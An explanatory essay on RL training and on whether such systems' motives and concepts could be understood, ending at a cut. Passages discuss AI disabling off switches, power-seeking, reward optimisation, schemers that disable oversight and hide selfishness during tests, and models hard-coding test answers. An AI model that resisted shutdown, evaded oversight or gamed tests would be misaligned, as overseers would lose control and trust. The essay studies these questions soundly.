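# Whether an AI Trained by Repeated Problem-Solving Would Be Comprehensible to Its Creators

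## How training by problem-solving works, and what it would mean to understand the result

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Engineers start with random values and run a training procedure that changes them a little at a time to improve the outputs, rather than setting the weights by hand. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system attempts a task, a grader (a program, a model or a person) gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. RL has produced programs that play chess and Go better than any human, and since about 2024 it has been a standard stage in building language models that do mathematics and write software.

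The makers of a system trained by problem-solving can read every weight and every line of the training code and still not know how it reaches an answer, or whether anything in it should be called a motive. Whether they could find out depends a good deal on what the training rewards and what the system had learned beforehand. It also depends on what counts as understanding, since the word covers several different achievements.

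### Gradient descent

Training needs a number for how wrong the system currently is, the loss. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives the basic rule in one line:

$$s \to s - \eta \nabla L$$

Here s is the full list of weights, L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The rule moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η controls the size of the step.

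Suppose a toy network has a single weight w that multiplies its input. The input is 2, the right output is 6, and w starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With η = 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Ten more rounds bring w to within a hundredth of 3. Training a large model applies the same arithmetic to billions of weights at once. Each round computes the loss on a random sample of the data, which is why the method's full name is stochastic gradient descent.

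### Rewards in place of answers

The toy example relied on somebody knowing that the answer was 6. In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, human writing supplies the correct answers. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token the author wrote.

RL dispenses with the supplied answer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put the two formulas side by side, and on paper the difference is small. Supervised training raises

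$$\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability that the model π gives to each token of a text y which somebody supplied in response to a problem x. The basic form of RL follows the gradient of the same sum multiplied by a reward R(y), and the text y now comes from the model itself. Whatever the model happened to write becomes the lesson, in proportion to how well it scored.

In games the system can supply its own opposition as well. This is self-play, and the cleanest example is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random weights and the rules of the game. For any position the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search procedure uses both to explore continuations and choose moves for the two sides. When the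 game ends, the rules give a result z of −1, 0 or +1, and gradient descent lowers the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term improves the forecast. The second moves the network's first guess about moves closer to π, which here stands for the moves the search preferred after looking ahead. The last keeps the weights θ small. Training uses no human games. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program with many features designed by people. The method also worked for Go and shogi, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

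### One update, worked with numbers

Language models get their version of this from RL with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. A common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI then used at larger scale, as it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt i gets an advantage, a score relative to its siblings:

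$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the checker gives four attempts rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Some implementations divide by n − 1 when they compute the standard deviation, which gives about 0.58 and advantages of ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention matters.) The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth attempts and lowers it for those in the other two.

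The first attempt is a tidy derivation of the right answer, and the second is just as tidy but has a mistake in its last line. The third is nonsense. The fourth switches between two languages and skips half the steps, but reaches the right number. Training reinforces the first and fourth equally. It makes the second less likely, along with the third, even though a teacher would have given the second most of the marks. The formula includes the reasoning only as the text whose probability rises or falls, and has no term for its readability.

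The full objective has other parts, but they change this less than one might hope. One limits how far a single update can move the model. Another penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which indirectly favours human-sounding text because the starting model learned from human text. But *DeepSeek-R1* gives this penalty a coefficient of 0.001, and the company replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference also moved away from the starting model. A format reward also checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. If all four attempts pass that check, the bonus raises every reward equally and cancels when the mean is subtracted.

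DeepSeek-AI left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The resulting model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, the text a model writes before answering. The original rewards did not include readability, so for the successor, R1, the company added a separate reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance.

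Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question. If one of the 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that questions the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves produce larger advantages. A method that worked once in 16 tries is therefore reinforced much more strongly than one that worked half the time, however strange it is.

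### The head start from human text

DeepSeek-AI describes R1-Zero as relying exclusively on RL, which is true only of the stage after pretraining. RL started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned to predict a vast amount of text and could solve 15.6% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition. RL raised that figure to 77.9%. This improvement was possible because the model could already solve some problems. A network with random weights would emit random tokens, so every attempt would score 0, every advantage would be 0, and the weights would never change. AlphaZero avoids this problem because even random play produces winners and losers.

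Morris and colleagues froze a language model with 7.6 billion weights and used RL to adjust only 13 numbers, which steer combinations of those weights. The model's average score over six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Adjusting all the weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the full gain. Thirteen numbers are too few to encode a new way of doing mathematics, so that part of the gain must have come from redirecting abilities the model already had from pretraining. But the model was small, and the researchers suspect that the pretraining data for its family of models included similar problems. The result also does not limit what a much longer run of RL could add.

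AlphaZero and language models trained with RL therefore provide unequal evidence about how foreign such systems might become. AlphaZero shows what problem-solving produces by itself, but only in board games, while a language model after RL shows how problem-solving changes a system already shaped by people's writing.

### Training compared with natural selection

People are products of natural selection, so if training were the same process, one might expect it to produce similar motives. The two processes are mathematically close. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that randomly mutating a network's weights, and accepting or rejecting each mutation according to its effect on the loss, is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise when the mutations are small. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a law formulated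 by Frank, under which natural selection and gradient descent share a general mathematical form but differ in how its parts are specified.

Motives would come from the filling-in. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals in a population differ, that the differences affect survival and reproduction, and that offspring resemble their parents. Arthur argues that natural selection is one case of cumulative selection, which needs only random variation, states that last for different lengths of time, and enough continuity for gains to build up. Gradient descent meets these conditions with a single network and no offspring. Random samples of data vary the weights, weights near a good setting change little because their gradients are small, and a small learning rate keeps each state close to the last. Arthur concedes that the gradient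 biases the variation, which makes the process more like breeding domestic animals. He offers the example mainly to stimulate ideas, and it is an analogy, though a better one than natural selection.

RL adds a second layer of variation, since the attempts at a problem differ at random and the grader sorts them. But an attempt has no descendants. The whole set of weights passes to the next step, including everything just learned, whereas an animal's offspring inherit its genes and not its experience. Evolution also acts indirectly, by shaping a genome that builds a brain, which then learns from its pains and pleasures. In RL, a programmer writes the reward and the update changes the weights directly. Contests between rival versions are optional too. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, let a new version take over only if it won more than 55% of its games against the current one. For AlphaZero,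 Silver and colleagues dropped that step and updated a single network continually.

Each step of RL or natural selection carries little information. Morris and colleagues argue that in RL everything useful comes through the reward, so k attempts marked right or wrong convey at most k bits, a bit being the content of one yes-or-no answer. R1-Zero trained on 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, so its correctness reward could have conveyed at most about 5.3 million bits in the entire run, roughly the information in ten novels at one bit per letter. Pretraining draws on far more text than that. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a bound for natural selection that rises with population size and variation in fitness. Under favourable assumptions, it would allow humans about 600 bits per generation, a rate they think selection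 is unlikely to have sustained. R1-Zero's limit of 512 bits per step is close to this figure only by coincidence, because the two limits apply to differently defined quantities. AlphaZero's updates also carry more information than its wins and losses, since the network learns which moves its search favoured at every position.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves copies behind, and hunger, fear of death and attachment to one's children plausibly exist because they served that end. In the worked example of a training update, nothing reproduces or dies and the score depends on a right answer, so the direct evolutionary reason to expect a will to live is missing. There are still two indirect reasons to expect one in language models. Staying in operation is useful for many other goals, though people have long disputed whether that alone would produce something like a survival instinct. A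 pretrained model has also learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who were afraid to die.

### What "comprehensible" could mean

At least four questions hide in the word, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

- Can people predict what it will do, including in situations unlike its training?
- Can they read the reasoning it states? A chain of thought is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. A model could write a lucid argument that had nothing to do with its answer.
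- Can they translate its internal concepts, the units of knowledge it uses to solve problems, into concepts that people have or could acquire?
- Can they identify its motives, in the sense of what its behaviour is organised to bring about?

AlphaZero is a good test of whether these kinds of understanding are really separate. It will predictably beat a club player, but almost nobody can predict which moves it will use to win. It gives no reasoning for its moves. Some of its concepts may be new to chess, and researchers have tried to teach a few of them to grandmasters. The programmers wrote down the reward, which makes its motive seem easier to identify, but a trained system can end up pursuing something that only coincided with reward during training.

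We tend to answer the four questions together when we think about other people. According to simulation theory, a common account in philosophy and psychology, we understand others partly by using our own mind as a model. I imagine being in your place, notice what I would want and conclude, and attribute that to you. On a rival account, we apply a learned theory of how people behave. Either way, we rely on experience with human minds. This works across cultures because people everywhere have similar bodies and needs and much the same mental equipment. There is little reason to trust it for a system that examines 80,000 chess positions a second and has never needed anything. Language models pose a different danger. They write as people do, so imagining oneself in their place feels natural and will often give the right prediction, but the reader gets no warning when the prediction is wrong.

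The alternative is interpretability, the study of what a trained network represents and computes internally. Researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input. If one layer of a chess network produces 256 numbers for each position, those numbers are a point in a 256-dimensional space. Researchers often look for a concept as a direction in that space, where positions further along it have more of the property. To find such a direction, they may train a probe, a simple model that predicts one chosen fact, such as whether the king is in check, from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers also have to choose the concept in advance,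 so a probe of this kind will miss any concept for which people have no name.

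## Arguments about what such a system would want

Training by problem-solving does not reward staying switched on, but people disagree about whether a wish to survive, or to be in charge, would develop anyway. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the last four years had shown AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) reports the speech, suggests that Harari's view of evolution was skewed, and asks whether a machine can want anything.

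Part of the trouble is that "want" can refer to either a drive or an instrumental goal. A drive, such as hunger, pushes an animal to act whatever its other plans are. An instrumental goal is pursued because it helps with another goal. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with much else they care about. The best-known argument that an AI would not care about survival concerns drives, while the best-known argument that it would concerns instrumental goals.

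### The case from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but does not supply the goal. Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, so every intelligent creature we know also has a survival instinct, and we have come to treat the two as one. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve that instinct, they argue, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

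Zador and LeCun add that even evolved intelligence does not always come with a desire for dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight over mates. This is reasonable evidence about dominance but not about the drive to survive, since a female elephant will still run from a fire. They also conclude that robots will remain under human command, which goes further than their argument supports, because it rules out only one source of unwanted motives and there may be others.

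Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, gives a more detailed version. An animal that fails to maintain itself leaves no descendants, so all its other traits depend on self-preservation. AI developers select weights, network designs, training procedures and data for performance on the tasks they care about, not for the system's own persistence. Drexler also argues that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all, a point that fits AlphaZero especially well. He also asks what would be trying to survive, since a company can run many copies of a model at once and update them all from their pooled experience. This preserves knowledge without preserving any individual copy.

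Drexler allows that AI systems could behave as if they wanted to live, but he separates foundational drives, like those of animals, from "contingent agency", which comes from particular choices in training and design. For language models, the obvious source of contingent agency is pretraining on human writing. That writing contains patterns of self-preservation, power-seeking and long-term planning, which a model can reproduce when its context prompts them. Drexler thinks these patterns would be easier to change than a real drive because they depend on context. That seems plausible, though he offers no measurements, and behaviour that appears only in some contexts is also easier to miss.

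### Breeding and domestication

One reply is that AI systems may be undergoing natural selection now, even if they did not in the past. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that commercial AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because there are many systems, they differ in how well they sell, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects selfish AI. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety Book*, likewise predicts that systems will by default be optimised for their own reproduction at the expense of human wellbeing.

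The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding meets the conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others, but breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Hendrycks's argument needs selection to be blind, which Lewontin's conditions do not require. Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. AI development scores low on several of his dimensions because companies copy ideas from unrelated systems, engineers replace whole designs at once, and the people doing the selecting can look ahead.

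They use "domesticated" to mean only that people control reproduction. A domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, they say, because an army could breed AI for lethality just as people have bred fighting dogs. Like Hendrycks, they expect that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, the systems would resist being switched off after enough generations.

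The comparison with selective breeding is better than the one with wild animals, but it depends on breeders noticing what they are breeding, and a grader that checks only the final number detects very little. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing how heredity works. That is true, but they also mention that breeding potatoes sometimes produced poisonous ones.

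Boudry and Friederich's answer to the problem of deception is weaker. A clever system might understand what the selectors are looking for and hide its selfishness. They object that this is close to circular, since a system must already be selfish before it has anything to hide. Their objection works only if selfishness can come only from selection. It might also come from instrumental reasoning, which they explicitly leave outside the scope of their paper.

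### Survival as a means

Like Zador and LeCun, Bostrom thinks that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury, offspring or reputation, and that it could be less like us than an alien would be, since the alien would have evolved. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent system could have calculating the digits of pi as its final goal.

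The usual objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognize what is worth wanting. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system could be excellent at planning and lack the faculty needed to understand them. His thesis is about what is possible, and he notes that it does not imply that giving a system a particular goal is easy. We therefore cannot use it to predict which goals training will produce. It implies only that we cannot assume a clever enough system would be wise or kind.

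Bostrom then asks how anyone could predict the behaviour of such a mind. One could trust that its designers gave it the goal they intended, or hope that it inherited human motives, which he discusses for minds copied directly from human brains. (A pretrained language model fits this case only partly, because it has copied a great deal of human writing but not a brain.) One could also look for things that would be useful whatever its goal was. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving itself, keeping its present goals, improving its reasoning and technology, and acquiring resources.

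The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the argument about survival by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose that a robot's objective counts a delivered coffee as 1 and everything else as 0, and that there is a 5% chance somebody will switch it off on the way. It could disable its off switch first, but doing so has a 1% chance of ruining the delivery. The expected value is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it. A robot that maximises this objective therefore disables the switch, even though it has no fear of death and its objective values only coffee.

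A designer can change the robot's choice by subtracting 0.1 for touching the switch, which lowers that option's score to 0.89. But the penalty does not cover locking the kitchen door. Another reply is that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives. Bostrom gives a counterexample in a footnote, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and acquire more resources for further checks. Each check slightly raises its confidence, and nothing in its goal penalizes checking. If each check carried even a small penalty, the agent would eventually stop.

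AlphaZero is a small, real example of instrumental goals in a system that learned from problem-solving alone. The rules of chess assign no value to the queen, and AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of the game. Yet it protects its queen in most positions and gives it up when that helps it win. It does nothing to protect the computer it runs on, because it represents only the chess game. The coffee argument applies only to a system that can represent its own shutdown and has a goal in the wider world that shutdown would affect.

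According to Drexler, the argument also requires that the system act on final goals, not merely reason about them. A model that drafts a plan for someone else to approve may have no stake in whether anyone carries it out. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly complains that we use "goal" both for an evolved creature's non-negotiable drives and for the narrow, context-dependent targets of software, which sits idle until someone asks it something.

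Nate Soares, a longtime proponent of the view that advanced AI would be dangerous by default, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that systems able to do long tasks will tend to want things. He uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, meaning that a system keeps steering towards an outcome. One critic objects that a person can draft a plan for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. A defender of Soares's view replies that this shows only that one can plan without wanting that particular outcome, not that one can do such work without wanting anything at all. Soares has a point about long tasks. A system that gave up at the first unexpected error would be useless for a month-long project, and one that works around errors may treat an off switch as another error. But this kind of wanting might last only as long as the task, which is roughly what Drexler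 recommends building.

### Counting goals

Alex Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A small case shows the idea. An agent can go left, which leads to one end state, A, or right, after which it can pick any of B, C and D. Draw a value for each end state at random, independently and from the same distribution, and assume that the agent always heads for the end state with the highest value. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so

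$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{3}{1 + 3} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

The argument can also be made by counting, without probability. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. In 6 of them A gets the 4, so the agent goes left. In the other 18 a different state gets the 4, so it goes right. If A is being switched off and staying on leaves 99 end states reachable, 99% of goals favour staying on. "Power" here means having many options, and the set-up includes no drive for it.

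The result depends on attaching values to end states. If the agent cares about the act of turning, so that "left" and "right" each get a random value, the split is even. Critics most often attack the other assumption, that goals are drawn at random. The three quarters was a proportion of possible goals, and training does not make all possible goals equally likely. Suppose A is "finish the task and stop", and training gives 900 systems out of 1,000 a goal that ranks A highest. Even if the other 100 have random goals, only three quarters of those go right, which is 75 systems, or 7.5% of the total.

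Defenders can answer that training settles only the values of outcomes it includes. Suppose the system met only A and B in training and learned to prefer A. That leaves 12 of the 24 orderings, and A is on top in 6 of them, so the share of goals that favour going right falls from three quarters to a half. If training also taught it to prefer A to C, 8 orderings remain and only 2 favour going right. This is less reassuring if many important outcomes never came up in training, and a system that acts in the real world will meet plenty of these. But neural networks value unfamiliar outcomes by extending what they learned from similar cases, not at random. Sometimes they do this in ways their makers intended and sometimes not, and the theorem cannot be used to predict which.

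The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for most of the goals an agent might have from the claim that superintelligent agents will in fact pursue it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts this distinction. Turner's theorem supports the first claim, for goals drawn in a certain way. The second also requires that agents be rational enough to act on power's usefulness, and that their likely goals resemble those counted in the theorem. In their review in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) likewise present the case that advanced AI would seek power as an argument that holds under certain assumptions.

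### Why the reward need not become the goal

Training might give a system the goal of getting reward, rather than a random goal. A sufficiently capable system with that goal might seize control of the computer that records its reward. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this view is mistaken about what reward does.

In the worked example of a training update, each attempt's advantage multiplied the change to the weights. The model never received that number as an input, and the update did not require the model to represent it. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The press strengthens whatever computations led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button changes its weights, it has no particular reason to press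 it, since thoughts about the button did not contribute to its earlier rewards. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer picks up rubbish.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Selecting for high reward does not single out such agents. If agents in a maze are always rewarded for reaching a goal square, and that square is the only red thing there, selection equally favours agents that seek the square and agents that seek red things. This is how goal misgeneralisation arises. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level when the designers wanted them to collect a coin.

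Turner's argument covers a particular family of methods, in which reward adjusts the tendency to act in certain ways. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that learn a model of what leads to reward and then plan with it, because they choose actions for the reward they expect. AlphaZero is partly like this, since it searches for moves that its network predicts will win. But it searches for a winning position on the board and has no concept of the number in the computer's memory that records the win. Turner does not expect this kind of search to produce a reward optimiser.

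In 2022 Turner argued that a system early in training was very unlikely to have thoughts about reward, so training would have no such thoughts to reinforce. He withdrew that argument in a later essay, because pretrained language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning (RL) begins. They have also read many stories about clever AIs obsessed with reward, and may come to imitate them. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce it spontaneously. His original argument therefore applies better to a system trained from scratch by problem-solving than to the language models that most people worry about.

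Turner also complains that people confuse reward optimisation with specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to complete a task. A model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass the tests is gaming the specification. It may or may not care about the score, and its chain of thought may not show which. "To get higher reward, I should do X" could express a real preference for reward, or a plan to get reward for the sake of something else. It could also be a loose way of saying "to do well", or a phrase picked up from reading about AI.

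### The analogy with genetic fitness

Turner's shortest argument is that selecting a system for X does not imply that the system will want X. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives left behind. But it produced people who want sex, sweet food and the company of friends, and who use contraception.

The human case is hard to fault as a counterexample, since one case is enough to break a supposed rule. Some writers also treat it as a forecast that AI systems will drift from their training goal as people drifted from fitness, but the two cases differ in ways that matter for that use. No early human had a concept of genetic fitness, so there was no desire for fitness that selection could strengthen, whereas a pretrained model already has a concept of reward. Also, nobody was watching human evolution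 and correcting it, whereas animal breeders do watch, and they have often got more or less the animal they wanted.

Learning within one lifetime may be a closer comparison, because a brain also has a reward system that changes it directly. People do not usually care only about activity in that system, and most would refuse to spend their lives wired to a machine that stimulated it. But many care somewhat about pleasure. Turner himself guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. A trained system might likewise care somewhat about reward, along with many other things.

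### Motives that survive training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researchers, proposed a way to compare these possibilities without deciding in advance what reward does. In their behavioral selection model, a system is a collection of cognitive patterns that each influence what it does. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. To predict which will still have influence once the system is in use, one asks which patterns lead to actions that get those same patterns selected.

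*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes several kinds of pattern that would do well in training. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or something close to it, such as reward. A schemer wants to be selected because that will give it power to pursue some other long-term goal later. A kludge is a bundle of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test results into the code.

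If the tests for a programming task have a loophole, the fitness-seeker exploits it to score well, the schemer exploits it to survive training, and the kludge exploits it out of habit. All three get the same reward, so the training update doesn't favour any of them. Once people are using the system, a schemer may try to disable oversight, and a fitness-seeker may look for new ways to control its score. A kludge will probably go on cutting corners, but is unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind it never practised.

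The model makes the coffee argument and the evolutionary argument easier to compare. Self-preservation could survive training as a means to something else, even though nobody selected for it directly, but so could a kludge that gives the system no interest in the future. The model does not show how likely each outcome is. It also leaves out what a system might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which could be the dominant influence, as the follow-up acknowledges. Much of what people want came from culture rather than selection on their ancestors' behaviour, and the follow-up predicts something similar for AI systems once they can remember and communicate over long periods.

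### What a test could check

A system could resist shutdown for different reasons, so observing resistance tells us little unless we also know when it occurs. If survival matters to the system only as a means to finish its task, resistance should be strongest when shutdown would leave the task unfinished, and should mostly vanish if the task is complete or another copy will finish it. Bostrom's argument implies the prediction about copies, since he thinks software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy and more reason to protect its goal. A survival drive like an animal's would persist even when nothing else was at stake. A pattern imitated from human writing might persist too, but it should change with the role the model is playing, and weaken if developers pretrained the model on text without stories about machines that fear death.

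Zador and LeCun's evolutionary argument applies most clearly to a system that never learned from human text. If they are right, such a system would show no concern for survival as an end in itself, even if it understood that it could be switched off. AlphaZero cannot be used to test this because it has no way to represent being switched off. A fair test would require training a system from scratch in an environment that includes the system's off switch, on tasks long enough for the switch to matter. If the system learned to guard the switch only while a task was unfinished, Bostrom's argument and the evolutionary one could both be right.

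Boudry and Friederich argue that as long as people decide which models to train and release, unwanted traits that developers check for should become rarer over generations. If selfish behaviour instead increased from one generation to the next despite serious efforts to remove it, that would count against their comparison with dogs.

Turner has stated what would prove him wrong about reward. Somebody would have to publish a system that, given a clear choice, takes reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across varied settings. The tendency must come from standard RL, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so, and the system must try to influence the reward signal itself. A second, stricter prediction concerns whether this would still happen without the influence of stories about badly behaved AI, for instance in a model that had never read about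 AI. That version is more relevant to what problem-solving does by itself.

Researchers can distinguish Mallen and Shlegeris's patterns only in situations where the patterns predict different behavior. For example, they could credibly tell a model that nobody will score its work. A fitness-seeker that cares about scores should then stop using the loophole, while a kludge should keep using it out of habit. A schemer is harder to detect because its best policy is to behave well whenever it suspects a test, and a capable schemer would suspect this one.

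## Arguments about whether its concepts could be translated into ours

Telling a system that nobody will score its work is a useful test of its motives only if we can find out whether it believed us. That requires translating the numbers inside the system into a statement such as "it thinks this attempt doesn't count". Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a translation must exist and whether anyone could find it. Almost all their arguments are theoretical, and few distinguish between systems that learned from human text and systems that learned only by solving problems.

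### Shared limits and simple ideas

One of the best-known optimistic arguments is about extraterrestrials. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that we could converse with cooperative aliens because all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, and these limits push them towards similar ideas.

Part of his case is about economy. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a creature that stored every scene whole would never meet the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. It has to group features into something like objects and break hard problems into easier ones. The same applies to a neural network, which also has to generalise from limited experience. But this argument shows only that a system will have objects of some kind. AlphaZero must group the contents of 64 squares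 somehow, but its groups need not match human concepts such as "a weak king" or "a strong centre".

The other part is what Minsky calls sparseness: very simple ideas have no close variants. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the simplest Turing machines, which are minimal computers defined by short tables of rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or looped. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. A mind that tried simple processes first would therefore find counting long before it found any alternative.

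Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. Suppose we want a number system with no 4. Then 2 + 2 has to equal something else, and if it equals 5, then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9. Once we make everything consistent, we have only renamed the numbers. If we instead declare 139 and 145 to be equal, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, so we can't use the system to keep count of objects reliably.

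Minsky describes his own arguments as "very weak". He accepts that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which come in many variants, and that his reasoning may cover only the early stages of a mind's development. He also warns that introspection is a poor guide to which of our ideas are simple, since standing on two feet feels easy but is hard. Neural networks raise a further doubt, because Minsky's search took programs in order of size, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network that is large from the start. Gradient descent may still favour simple solutions, but what is simple for a network need not be simple for a person. It is therefore reasonable to expect a very capable system to share our arithmetic, but this would not help us much in explaining a move such as AlphaZero's bishop sacrifice.

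### Whether anything could be wholly untranslatable

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued that we cannot make sense of a system of concepts that is completely untranslatable into our own. He ties concepts to language, so two speakers share a conceptual scheme if we can translate between their languages. An alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences were largely true but which nobody could translate. Davidson objects that we do not understand "true", as applied to a language, apart from translation. We know what would make the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true because we can translate it as "snow is white". If we could not translate any sentence of a language, he thinks, we would have no reason to call its sentences true, or to call it a language.

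Davidson considers whether a chain of translations could lead us to a language that can't be translated into ours. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we should wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

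Davidson makes a different argument about partial failures of translation. Suppose a ketch sails by and a friend calls it a "handsome yawl". Both boats have two masts, in slightly different positions. The friend has either misjudged the boat or uses the word differently, and if he has a good view, we usually conclude that he uses the word differently. We can conclude this only because we assume that most of his other beliefs are right. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and Davidson thinks we can't interpret anybody without it. No evidence can then force us to attribute a remaining disagreement to different concepts rather than different beliefs.

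Davidson's argument is about speakers, and AlphaZero does not speak, so the argument does not imply that AlphaZero's activations can be translated. If every attempt to translate them failed, a follower of Davidson could say that we had no grounds for calling them concepts. That would be consistent, but we would still not know how AlphaZero wins. Davidson also does not conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because if we cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either.

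Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, give two reasons why Davidson's method might fail with an AI. First, we might recognise that the system was sorting things into categories but find that none of our categories sorted them the same way. Second, the method needs a subject that has beliefs and desires, or at least acts rationally, and an AI may have nothing like desires. The second reason applies well to AlphaZero. Its forecast of a game's result is a little like a belief, but the preference for winning is largely in the search procedure its programmers wrote.

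Charity is also risky when interpreting a system that knows more than we do. The interpreter looks for readings that make the system right, but can judge what is right only by their own beliefs. If the system is correct and the interpreter is mistaken, the reading that produces the most agreement between them may be wrong.

### Natural latents

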